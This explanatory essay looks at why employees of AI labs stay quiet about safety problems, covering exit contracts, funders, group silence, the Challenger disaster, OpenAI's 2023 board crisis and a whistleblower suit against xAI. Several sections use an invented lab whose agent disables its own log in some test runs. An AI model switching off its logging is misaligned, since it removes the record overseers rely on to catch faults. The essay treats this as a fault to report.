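### Contracts at other AI companies

Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms, though there is no sign that it threatened vested equity. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some past severance agreements included them, and that some were unclear about whether people could disclose the terms. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had begun removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

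In November 2026, Google DeepMind employees were still disputing a contract clause that bars some London staff from criticizing Google even after they leave. The Washington Post had seen an employment contract and interviewed two current workers, according to *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026). Google says it doesn't enforce the clause against former staff and has changed the terms for new hires. Employees want it removed from existing contracts too, because an executive's assurance is less certain than a contract. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of them joined a discussion group about the clause. One worker said that even if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

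British law overrides contract terms that would block a legally protected whistleblowing report, but most people deciding whether to speak have no lawyer to tell them which reports qualify. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose little by deleting it. Transformer reported that Meta did enforce its contract with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, using an arbitration clause to stop her from promoting her critical book about the company.

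Confidentiality rules still apply when non-disparagement agreements end. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could make it a trade secret under Saunders's distinction. The researchers maintained in their letter that one of them, Mikita Balesni, had removed sensitive details before sharing material (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without seeing the documents.

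All of these companies are large. Nobody seems to have collected exit contracts from labs of about 15 people, so it's unclear how common such terms are there. A job candidate can ask to see the exit papers before accepting an offer, and the founder's reaction may also be informative.

### What investors can and cannot overrule

Many of a young company's investors have no formal power, though they seem like natural people to approach about a founder. The earliest investors often put in money through agreements that convert into shares later and usually give them no vote or board seat in the meantime. In the first large round, the lead investor typically gets one board seat and vetoes over matters such as selling the company or issuing new shares that rank above its own. These vetoes protect the investment and don't normally cover the launch of a model.

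On a board of two founders and one investor, the founders can outvote the investor whenever they agree. Shares with extra votes can give a single founder even more control. Suppose a founder owns 30 percent of a lab and each of those shares carries ten votes, while all other shares carry one. The founder then has 81 percent of the votes, and could sell down to just over 9 percent of the company and still have a majority.

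Large investors sometimes accept no control. Court filings reported in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, no board seats and no right to send an observer to board meetings. At a small lab, an investor without votes can still refuse to fund the next round, which may persuade a founder who is running out of cash.

An investor may not want to use that influence for safety. A venture fund owns stakes in many companies and makes most of its profit from a few of them, so it can tolerate a lot of risk in each. It would want to know about a fault that could cost the lab $20 million, but it has less reason to care about harm to outsiders that the lab will never pay for. An employee who approaches an investor also has to assume that the investor may tell the founder right away.

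### When one donor pays for much of a field

Nonprofit AI safety groups have no shares to offer, but many depend on the same donor. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, distributes money mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million through a single call for technical safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants that year, most of it related to AI.

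Todd's estimate is two years old, and the field's funding has been changing quickly. It also leaves out government money and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Some of the employees who cashed out $14 billion may become donors, which would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures. But a group funded by donations from Anthropic or OpenAI staff could find it awkward to criticize those companies. This problem already exists to some degree, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

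Suppose a 12-person safety nonprofit spends $3 million a year, gets 60 percent of it from one funder, and has $1.5 million in reserve. If that funder withdraws, the group runs out of money in ten months. If other donors take the withdrawal as a bad sign and half of the remaining funding goes too, it runs out in seven and a half. A director who publishes a criticism of the funder, or of a lab the funder likes, therefore puts 11 colleagues' salaries at risk.

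### Do grantees censor themselves?

The best-known claim that concentrated funding discourages criticism comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote "Democratising Risk" in 2021. They argued that research on threats to humanity's survival relied too heavily on one set of values and assumptions, which many of the field's funders shared. In an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper's reception, Cremer wrote that some readers had engaged generously and improved the argument, while others had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars had told Cremer and Kemp privately that people who criticized central figures could lose their funding, with Open Philanthropy named as one example. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified.

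The effective altruism movement supplies much of AI safety's staff and money. In January 2023, about ten of its members anonymously criticized the movement in "Doing EA Better". They thought many people agreed with them but kept quiet to protect their careers and their chances of future grants, and they gave the same reason for their own anonymity. They also thought the movement welcomed criticism of details but resisted criticism of its basic assumptions and of how it distributed power.

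These accounts are evidence that people were afraid and, in Cremer's case, that fear led some of them to discourage publication, but not that a funder punished anyone. OpenAI's own emails record its threats to departing staff, whereas nothing comparable from a philanthropic AI safety funder seems to have become public.

Funders can point out that they have paid for disagreement. In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk, and a contest the year before offered $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism. Readers also heavily upvoted both critical posts, which suggests that the movement can tolerate criticism. The critics can answer that a prize for challenging a funder's ideas does little to reassure someone who wants to challenge its grants or its ties to a lab.

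A funder must also be free to reject work it considers weak, and rejected critics can rarely tell why they failed. If a funder turns down 80 percent of applicants, it will reject, on average, eight out of ten critics even if it treats them like everyone else. Those eight may all suspect retaliation, and their friends will hear about it. Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work in 2024, including work by some groups in the online rationality community, and decisions like that can frighten other grantees whatever the reasons. A funder could test for bias by having people who don't know the applicants' names or public statements rescore a sample of proposals.

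No survey appears to have measured how often AI safety grantees keep quiet because of funding. James-Hartree's "prestige tax" survey covered a closely related subject but had no results by September 2026.

### Funders as independent listeners

A funder can also give employees access to someone the founder can't fire. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit with several dozen employees, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would lead to good research and give it influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. An employee could in principle have taken a concern to Karnofsky, whose salary didn't depend on OpenAI.

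But Karnofsky was not very independent of the people at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy. It also disclosed that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. An employee worried about either man's work might well have hesitated to approach him. There seems to be no public record of whether any employee ever brought him a safety concern.

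Funders could also make a reporting channel a condition of funding. In 2018, Wellcome, a British foundation that pays for medical research, began requiring the institutions it funds to have a policy on bullying and harassment and to tell it about formal investigations. That year, it withdrew £3.5 million from a leading cancer geneticist after complaints from 45 current and former colleagues led to an independent investigation. The case concerned bullying at a large institute. No AI funder is publicly known to have set a similar condition for safety concerns.

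For a 15-person lab, the condition could be short. The founder would agree not to use non-disparagement terms and to give every employee a contact at the funder who had no part in choosing the grant or investment. The funder would also need a response milder than withdrawing its money. If the researcher knew that reporting the six runs could close the lab, she might be even less likely to speak, because her colleagues' jobs would be at risk as well as her own. The funder could instead offer to cover the $300,000 cost of a two-week delay.

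## How a committed group stays silent together

Money and contracts put pressure on employees individually. A group can also go quiet without any threat, because its members follow one another's example. In the invented lab, the researcher and two of her colleagues may each have taken the others' silence as reassurance.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately doubt something but each believes the others accept it. People know why they are keeping quiet but have to guess why others are. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologists Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland gave students an article that was almost impossible to understand and told them they could ask for help, but nobody did. The students attributed their own silence to embarrassment but tended to assume that the others had understood more.

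Company directors do this too, although it is their job to object. For a 2005 study, James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors (board members who don't work for the company) at 228 US firms. The directors tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared their worries about the firm's strategy, which made them less likely to raise those worries in meetings.

People also mislead one another by pretending to agree. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. An engineer who nods at a launch plan he thinks is reckless withholds his concern and also gives anyone at the table who shares it a false reason to think they are alone.

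### Ten people with the same doubt

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a threshold model of how small differences between people can decide whether a whole group acts. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will.

Suppose ten employees privately think a launch should wait. One of them will say so unprompted. Another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who will speak only after the other nine. At the Monday meeting, the boldest person objects, which prompts the next to speak, and within minutes the founder has heard ten objections.

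Now suppose that the employee who needed to hear only one colleague object before speaking up misses the meeting. The boldest person still objects, but everyone else in the room needs to hear at least two objections, so nobody follows. The founder counts one objection among nine employees and reasonably concludes that the other eight are happy to go ahead.

| How many colleagues the absent person needed to hear | Objections from the other nine |
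|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 |

If each of the ten is equally likely to be away, an average of 4.5 of the remaining nine will object, even though all nine have the same doubt. In Granovetter's own example, all 100 people in a crowd riot, but if one of them is replaced by someone slightly more cautious, only one person breaks a window. Two groups with almost identical opinions can therefore behave very differently, so a group's behavior is a poor guide to what its members think.

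The person most willing to speak up is also the one a lab is most likely to lose. Hirschman expected the people who care most about quality to leave first, and OceanGate fired David Lochridge after he raised safety concerns. Once that person is gone, nobody is left to speak first and prompt others to follow, even if every remaining employee is as worried as before.

The ten employees might all know that everyone has doubts and still each want somebody else to speak first. An anonymous poll showing that all ten favored waiting would correct pluralistic ignorance, but it would help less with a shared reluctance to speak first.

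In practice, people's thresholds for speaking up also change. In the fall of 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired for allegedly sharing confidential information, wrote to its safety committees. They warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that everyone was "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Whichever side is right about what the researchers did, employees who can't tell what got a colleague fired will probably wait for more people to speak up before they do.

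### What a shared mission adds

Many people join AI organizations because they believe the work could decide humanity's future. The most detailed accounts of how that belief affects what people say come from a few small nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on keeping advanced AI aligned with human values. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning and self-improvement for much the same circle of people. Leverage Research, led by Geoff Anders, mainly studied psychology but also had a plan for improving the world.

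A mission affects who joins. Jessica Taylor chose a research job at MIRI in 2015 over a better-paid offer from Google because she thought the work mattered more. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) recalls keeping quiet for years, partly out of fear. She suspects that if she had tended to trust her own judgment over the organization's account, she "probably wouldn't have been hired in the first place". *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay published by Brookings, urges AI workers to resist some labs' habit of hiring only "true believers".

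A mission can also turn a disagreement about facts into a question of loyalty or rank. When Taylor doubted that human-level AI was close, someone in the community told her she must consider herself better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky himself would reject this way of arguing. A junior researcher who could defend her forecast with evidence is instead asked to defend a claim to be wiser than the founder, which she can hardly do.

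The mission can also lead to secrecy. MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, and to go through an executive instead. Colleagues also discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, because they thought public discussion could bring it sooner. Such rules make sense if dangerous ideas can leak. But they also stop the chain in the threshold model, because employees don't hear the objections that would prompt them to speak up.

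#### The careless rival

Perhaps the most effective argument against raising a safety concern is itself a safety argument, that if this lab slows down, a less careful one will build the technology first. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes AI companies using a version of this argument when they warn that their models could be catastrophic and then say they must build them before worse people do.

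This argument weakens the researcher's moral reason for speaking up rather than adding to her fear. She would have given up $50,000 for a two-week delay, $41,500 for reasons of conscience and $8,500 because of her shares. If she comes to believe that the delay would do the world as much harm as good, only the $8,500 remains. A one-in-five chance of getting the delay is then worth $1,700 to her, against an expected punishment of $30,000. Even if the founder cut that expected punishment by nine-tenths, to $3,000, she would still keep quiet.

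The argument may be correct, because a careless rival could win. But whether it justifies this launch depends on how likely a two-week delay is to change who wins and how much worse the rival would be. A founder who gives the same answer whether the agent switched off its log in 6 runs or 60 isn't weighing the fault.

#### When colleagues are also housemates

Perhaps half of Leverage's members lived in an apartment building that the organization ran, according to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), an anonymous post by an outsider who had made friends there. Paid members had sessions with a "trainer" who judged their work and acted as a kind of therapist. Zoe Curzi, a former member, wrote in an October 2021 essay that trainers did deep psychological work with people they lived with, relied on for friendship or made funding decisions about. Someone in that position who loses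 a manager's goodwill may also lose her home, her friends and the person she confides in.

The overlap persists in milder forms. Transformer reported that Bay Area AI safety researchers commonly have close friends, partners and former coworkers in one another's offices and at the big labs, and warned that groupthink in this bubble can be mistaken for truth. The same ties let researchers share information quickly. They may also reduce pluralistic ignorance, because friends tell each other things over dinner that they wouldn't say in a meeting. Westphal and Bednar found that directors misjudged one another's views less on boards with more friendships. Friendship may therefore help colleagues discover a shared doubt but make it more painful to raise with a founder who is also a friend.

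Commitment to a mission can also push people to speak. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's mission had been "central to our lives", and they gave this as a reason to object. Employees can hold a founder to the mission, provided they don't treat the founder as the only judge of what it requires.

### How far to trust these accounts

Taylor's post came out within days of Curzi's. She wrote that speaking was easier now that Curzi had, especially since readers had received Curzi's essay well. In Granovetter's terms, her threshold was about one other person speaking first.

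Her account drew serious objections. Taylor had suffered a psychotic break in October 2017 and connected it partly to the atmosphere around MIRI and CFAR. In a comment on her post, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander placed much of the blame on a circle of MIRI's critics to which she had belonged, while conceding that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), where she noted that her post's score had fallen from above 200 to 61 after his comment, which had a score of 382. Readers may have found his explanation better, but anyone else thinking of posting could also see the scores.

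Nate Soares of MIRI also replied. He believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but thought she had misconstrued several conversations, including one about his plans for averting disaster from AI. He hesitated to say so because former employees might conclude they couldn't complain in public without their old employer stepping in. Neither reply disputes the rule against asking colleagues about their work, which matters more here than the cause of Taylor's illness. Taylor did not regret choosing MIRI.

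Leverage's founder, Anders, accepted much of the blame. He apologized to Curzi and named his own arrogance as a recurring factor in the project's failures. The anonymous outsider knew former members who felt severely harmed and others who thought the experiment deeply worthwhile. One former member who remembered Leverage fondly had stayed out of the online debate for fear of a backlash, and learned that a friend had taken the lack of defenders as silent agreement with the critics. Pluralistic ignorance can therefore also lead people to overestimate how many members agree with the critics.

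An invitation to talk may come too late to help. CFAR held an event where current and former staff tried to say what had gone unsaid. CFAR's former curriculum director declined to attend because he could not make himself believe that he would be welcome or safe, though he stressed that this was about him and not the event. All of these accounts come from people who chose to write, years later, about organizations they had strong feelings about, so they show how a mission can discourage speech but not how often it does.

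### The OpenAI staff letter

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive after senior colleagues complained about his honesty. Within three days, most of the staff had signed a letter that warned of mass departures unless the board reinstated Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman and then resigned (Fortune, 2023). In the end more than 700 of about 770 employees signed, which looked like near-unanimous support for Altman.

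One of the signers was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", the Associated Press reported. He changed sides after Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff and most of them threatened to leave. *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) quotes his testimony: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she too had signed to keep the company from falling apart, not because she supported Altman.

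Their signatures don't quite fit Kuran's idea of preference falsification, because both seem to have sincerely preferred Altman's return to the end of OpenAI. But the letter recorded only support for his return, not the reasons for it, and signers had no way to add that they didn't trust him. Colleagues who read a signature as trust in Altman were wrong in at least these two cases.

The case for signing the letter also grew stronger as more people signed. The board could easily have ignored a threat to leave from 20 employees, and a doubter could have refused to sign without endangering the company. Once several hundred had signed, OpenAI would collapse unless the board gave way, and refusing to sign could no longer save it. Refusing had also become conspicuous, since only a few dozen people had not signed.

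Employees had other reasons as well. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares when the board acted, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). Piedmont Exedra reported that former board member Tasha McCauley testified the board had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been an "evil coup". Her account of the calls is second-hand, but if they took place, many employees heard the founders' version before they had a full account from the board.

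It would be just as wrong to conclude that most signers secretly distrusted Altman. Two people's motives are weak evidence of the motives of 700 others, and these two were unusual. Sutskever had helped start the crisis, and Campbell worked on safety and testified for Musk's side. Both also described their motives two and a half years later.

The letter also did not measure opinion about safety. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive the board had just chosen, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. An employee could have thought that OpenAI was reckless and still thought that Altman was the best person to run it.

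Brookings cites the episode as evidence that AI researchers have unusual power, since so few people can do their jobs. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe a later staff revolt that also succeeded. But in 2023 the staff had a job offer from Microsoft, and their ousted chief executive wanted what they were demanding. Employees of a 15-person lab who want to stop its founder's launch have neither advantage.

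### When a known fault starts to look normal

Sometimes a group keeps quiet about a danger because its members no longer see it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, judged that the ring still had a margin of safety and a backup behind it, and kept flying. Later flights also had erosion, sometimes worse. Each time, the shuttle returned safely and the engineers widened their analysis to accept the new damage, until they came to expect erosion that they would once have counted as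 a failure.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying in the unusual cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke. Vaughan concluded that those involved had mostly followed the rules, and that what they accepted as normal had shifted over several years. That shift also weakened the engineers' position, because their own earlier analyses had supported flying with damaged O-rings.

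The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if the fault destroyed one flight in 25, there would be about a 38 percent chance (0.96^24) of 24 safe returns.

The same thing could happen at a lab in a few months. Suppose an early version of the agent switched off its log in 1 of 200 test runs. The team looked for harm, found none and moved on. The next version did it in 3 runs, which seemed close enough to 1, and the launch version does it in 6. Nobody would have approved 6 at the start, when the design required the log to stay on at all times, but by now the team compares each result with the last one it accepted.

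No organization can treat every oddity as an emergency forever, and some turn out to be harmless. It helps to distinguish faults that did no damage for a known reason from faults that just haven't done any yet. NASA was a huge agency whose formal reviews left Vaughan a paper trail, but a small lab may leave no record of what it used to consider unacceptable.

### When quiet is real agreement

A team may be quiet because its members agree with the founder, though the explanations so far assume that they have doubts. People who think a founder's plan is dangerous are unlikely to apply to work on it, and employees who come to think so can leave. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organizations grow more uniform because they attract, select and keep similar people.

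Dissent can shrink quickly when doubters leave faster than their colleagues. Suppose that 8 of a lab's 20 employees doubt the plan. Each year half of the doubters leave, along with a tenth of everyone else, and the lab hires nobody. After two years, 2 doubters and about 10 others remain, so the doubters' share of the staff has fallen from 40 percent to 17 percent. Even if every doubter spoke freely throughout, far fewer people would be voicing concerns than before.

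This objection is strong and probably explains much of the harmony in small labs, but it should not reassure a founder much. If a lab hires only people who already accept the plan, their agreement is no evidence that the plan is right.

The same person can also stay silent at first and leave later. After Altman's return, Campbell worried that the new board members lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She stayed for about a year and left when OpenAI dissolved her team. Her signature in 2023 would have made her look like a supporter, and she was no longer on staff to be surveyed in 2025.

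One way to help separate the explanations is to ask each employee privately whether she thinks the launch should wait, and then to have her guess how many of her colleagues think it should.

| | Employees who want to wait | Their guess about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | Few | Few |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Many | Few |
| Nobody wants to go first | Many | Many |

In a lab of 15, people may not trust the poll to be private. A survey method called randomized response partly solves this. Each of the 14 employees secretly flips a coin, writes "wait" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails, so a "wait" doesn't prove that its writer has doubts. If nobody had doubts, the founder would expect about 7 such answers and would see 11 or more only 3 percent of the time, so a count of 12 would be hard to dismiss. But the founder can't reliably tell two doubters from none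 this way, and a concern like the researcher's may start with one person.

Documents written before the outcome, such as Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 email, are better evidence than memories. People who speak after a founder has lost power have reason to exaggerate their earlier doubts, as Kuran observed of revolutions. Exit interviews are useful for the same reason, if someone other than the founder conducts them and the departing employee is free to criticize.

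If a team really agrees, the first person to object should remain alone. If several colleagues follow within days, they probably had doubts already, though some may just be joining the new side. A lone objector proves little either way, because in the ten-person example nine people wanted to wait and only one objected. No small AI lab appears to have published even the two-question poll.

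## What happens after someone speaks

Suppose the researcher in the invented lab does tell the founder about the six runs, and her colleagues hear about it by lunchtime. They will revise their estimates of *q*, the chance of punishment, based on how the founder treats her, and their estimates of *p*, the chance that speaking up makes a difference, based on whether the launch date moves.

### What one response teaches a small lab

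Staff at a young lab have few earlier cases to learn from, so a single response from the founder can change their expectations a lot. Suppose a researcher raises a safety concern, and a colleague puts the chance that she will be punished at 15 percent, but with only as much confidence as four earlier cases would give him. That is equivalent to 0.6 punishments in 4 cases. If the founder fires her, the colleague's estimate rises to 1.6 in 5, or 32 percent. If the founder thanks her, it falls to 0.6 in 5, or 12 percent. The firing moves his estimate by 17 points and the thanks by only 3, because he already expected the founder to behave decently. At a large company where staff knew of 100 earlier cases, the same firing would raise a 15 percent estimate to about 16 percent.

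The damage is also slow to repair. With the stakes in the earlier worked example, an employee would speak only if the chance of punishment was below 5 percent. The colleague's estimate would fall below that after he saw more than eight good responses in a row. After one firing, he would need to see more than 27, and a lab of 15 people may never have that many serious concerns. This simple model counts every case equally, but people probably give a vivid firing more weight.

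Employees can learn only from what they see. If the founder privately thanks a researcher for raising a safety concern and delays the launch, but tells everyone else that a supplier was late, the staff will conclude that nobody objected or that objecting did nothing.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker provide some of the few figures on how often people who report wrongdoing suffer for it. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each case in interviews and press reports.

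| Outcome for the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

The ranges reflect gaps in the sources. Seventeen people definitely met retaliation, and for three more Beri and Baker could not tell.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside the organization and half outside. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside. A founder who brushes off a first report may therefore hear about the same concern later from a regulator or a journalist. Although all 30 spoke up, at least 43 percent had feared retaliation and at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act.

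Beri and Baker acknowledge that they could study only people whose reports had come to light, so an employee would be mistaken to use 57 percent as her own estimate of *q*. The figure is too high if retaliation is what made some of these cases famous. But a list of notable whistleblowers also leaves out anyone whose boss frightened her into dropping a concern, which would make the figure too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

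The sample is also a poor match for small labs. Between 57 and 73 percent of the cases involved organizations with more than 10,000 employees, and the median organization had about 38,000. Intelligence agencies and energy companies were the most common settings. An employee who falls out with a manager at a large organization may be able to transfer to another department, which isn't an option in a 15-person lab. The sample includes David Lochridge of OceanGate, a small submersible company, but one case is not enough to show whether small firms treat people better or worse.

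### The complaints that reached OpenAI's board

OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 is probably the best-documented case in which senior AI staff took complaints about a founder to people who could overrule him. The board then had six members: the co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Because a nonprofit controlled the company, four of them could fire Altman without asking investors. Much of the public record comes from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

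Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In a deposition the previous October, he said he had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, which gave Sutskever and the three outsiders a majority.

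Even then, Sutskever started cautiously. The Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) reports Toner's video testimony that the decision began when Sutskever reached out to confide some of his concerns. Keach Hagey's 2025 book on Altman describes Sutskever as so nervous at first that he did little more than suggest Toner talk to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He later sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo in a disappearing email because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the problem go away if he heard about it.

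Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member, yet he waited a year before writing to the outside directors in secret. A junior researcher has none of his standing, and her lab may have no outside directors.

#### A pattern that nobody saw whole

Toner told the court that the decision had no single cause. She described a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. The directors had to piece that pattern together from several people's experiences, much like the hidden profile in the invented lab's launch meeting.

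Murati's concern was that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a director until early 2023, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with board members. Her testimony calls for more caution than Murati's because she is an executive at one of Musk's companies and the mother of four of his children. Toner and McCauley, who also testified, had written in The Economist in 2024 that senior leaders privately told the board of "a toxic culture of lying".

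The incident most relevant to safety involved GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023. In Hagey's account, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go before the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. Hagey also reports that Altman once told directors this safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but that Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

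If Altman knowingly misreported the lawyer's advice, he removed a safety check by deceiving the person responsible for the technology. But he may have misunderstood a hurried conversation, which happens often in a company growing that fast. A director who heard only about GPT-4 Turbo could reasonably have accepted that explanation. A misunderstanding becomes less plausible as similar incidents accumulate, provided they are independent and accurately described. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that much of his memo rested on what Murati had told him, and that he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

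#### Why Altman came back

Altman returned five days after OpenAI's board fired him, largely because Microsoft's offer to hire the staff had made their threat to leave believable. Publicly, the directors had said only that he was "not consistently candid" with them.

The directors also struggled to explain themselves to Murati, whom they had made interim chief executive. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, had pressed them for a fuller justification, and was worried about "the company completely blowing up". According to Hagey, the directors felt unable to tell other executives that Murati had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. Because they kept her confidence, everyone else had to guess what the evidence was.

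Murati's position shows why an employee may hesitate even when a board is willing to listen. She seems to have wanted the directors to know about Altman's conduct and perhaps restrain it, but their one decisive power was to fire him. Many people will not complain if the board is likely either to do nothing or to cause an upheaval that could destroy the company. A board that could order a safety review, or take one decision away from the chief executive, would give employees a less drastic option.

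Toner and McCauley lost their board seats as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Murati that September. Neither departure proves retaliation, since Murati kept a senior post for ten months and later founded her own company. But colleagues had good reason to lower their estimates of *p*, because they could see that the strongest internal check on Altman had failed and that all four of its best-known participants were gone within a year.

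#### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman disputed the witnesses' descriptions of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court, the Associated Press reported. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg.

A review that OpenAI commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale gives him some support. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because OpenAI released only the summary.

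The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Musk had claimed that OpenAI strayed from its mission to benefit humanity, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his colleagues or whether the old board was right to fire him. The testimony is still valuable because the witnesses spoke under oath about specific events, but they did so two and a half years after the firing, in a case brought by a competitor who wanted Altman removed.

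### Devin Kim's allegations against xAI

Devin Kim was one of the first people xAI hired in 2024, the year after Musk founded it, and soon rose to a leadership position. On June 9, 2026, he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in California for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim claims he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety as it developed Grok, its chatbot. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety.

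In his complaint, Kim blames his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rather than Musk. He says Musk expected xAI to put proper safety testing in place, and alleges that Ba ignored those instructions, rejected Kim's proposals and then dismissed him (Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

If that is accurate, the concern stopped at the fourth step of the path. The presentation could have put it before people senior to Ba, but the person whose decisions Kim was questioning had the power to fire him before he gave it. At a lab with two founders, one founder's support for safety may not protect staff from the other. The allegation also helps Kim's case, because it makes him look like an employee carrying out the owner's wishes rather than resisting them.

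Kim's lawyers describe the danger in terms of lawbreaking, writing that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including discrimination and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This wording may matter a good deal in court because California's general whistleblower law covers only lawbreaking. It may also differ from what Kim said at work, since the lawyers wrote the complaint months later to meet a legal test.

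In October 2026 Kim repeated some of his claims at a New York City Council hearing. According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), he said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and he said his boss had called AI safety useless because AI "will kill us all anyway". Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government-relations manager at SpaceX, said at the hearing that she did not know about his dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. But someone in that job may not know why an engineer was dismissed a year earlier, and Castillo Madrid neither confirmed nor denied Kim's account.

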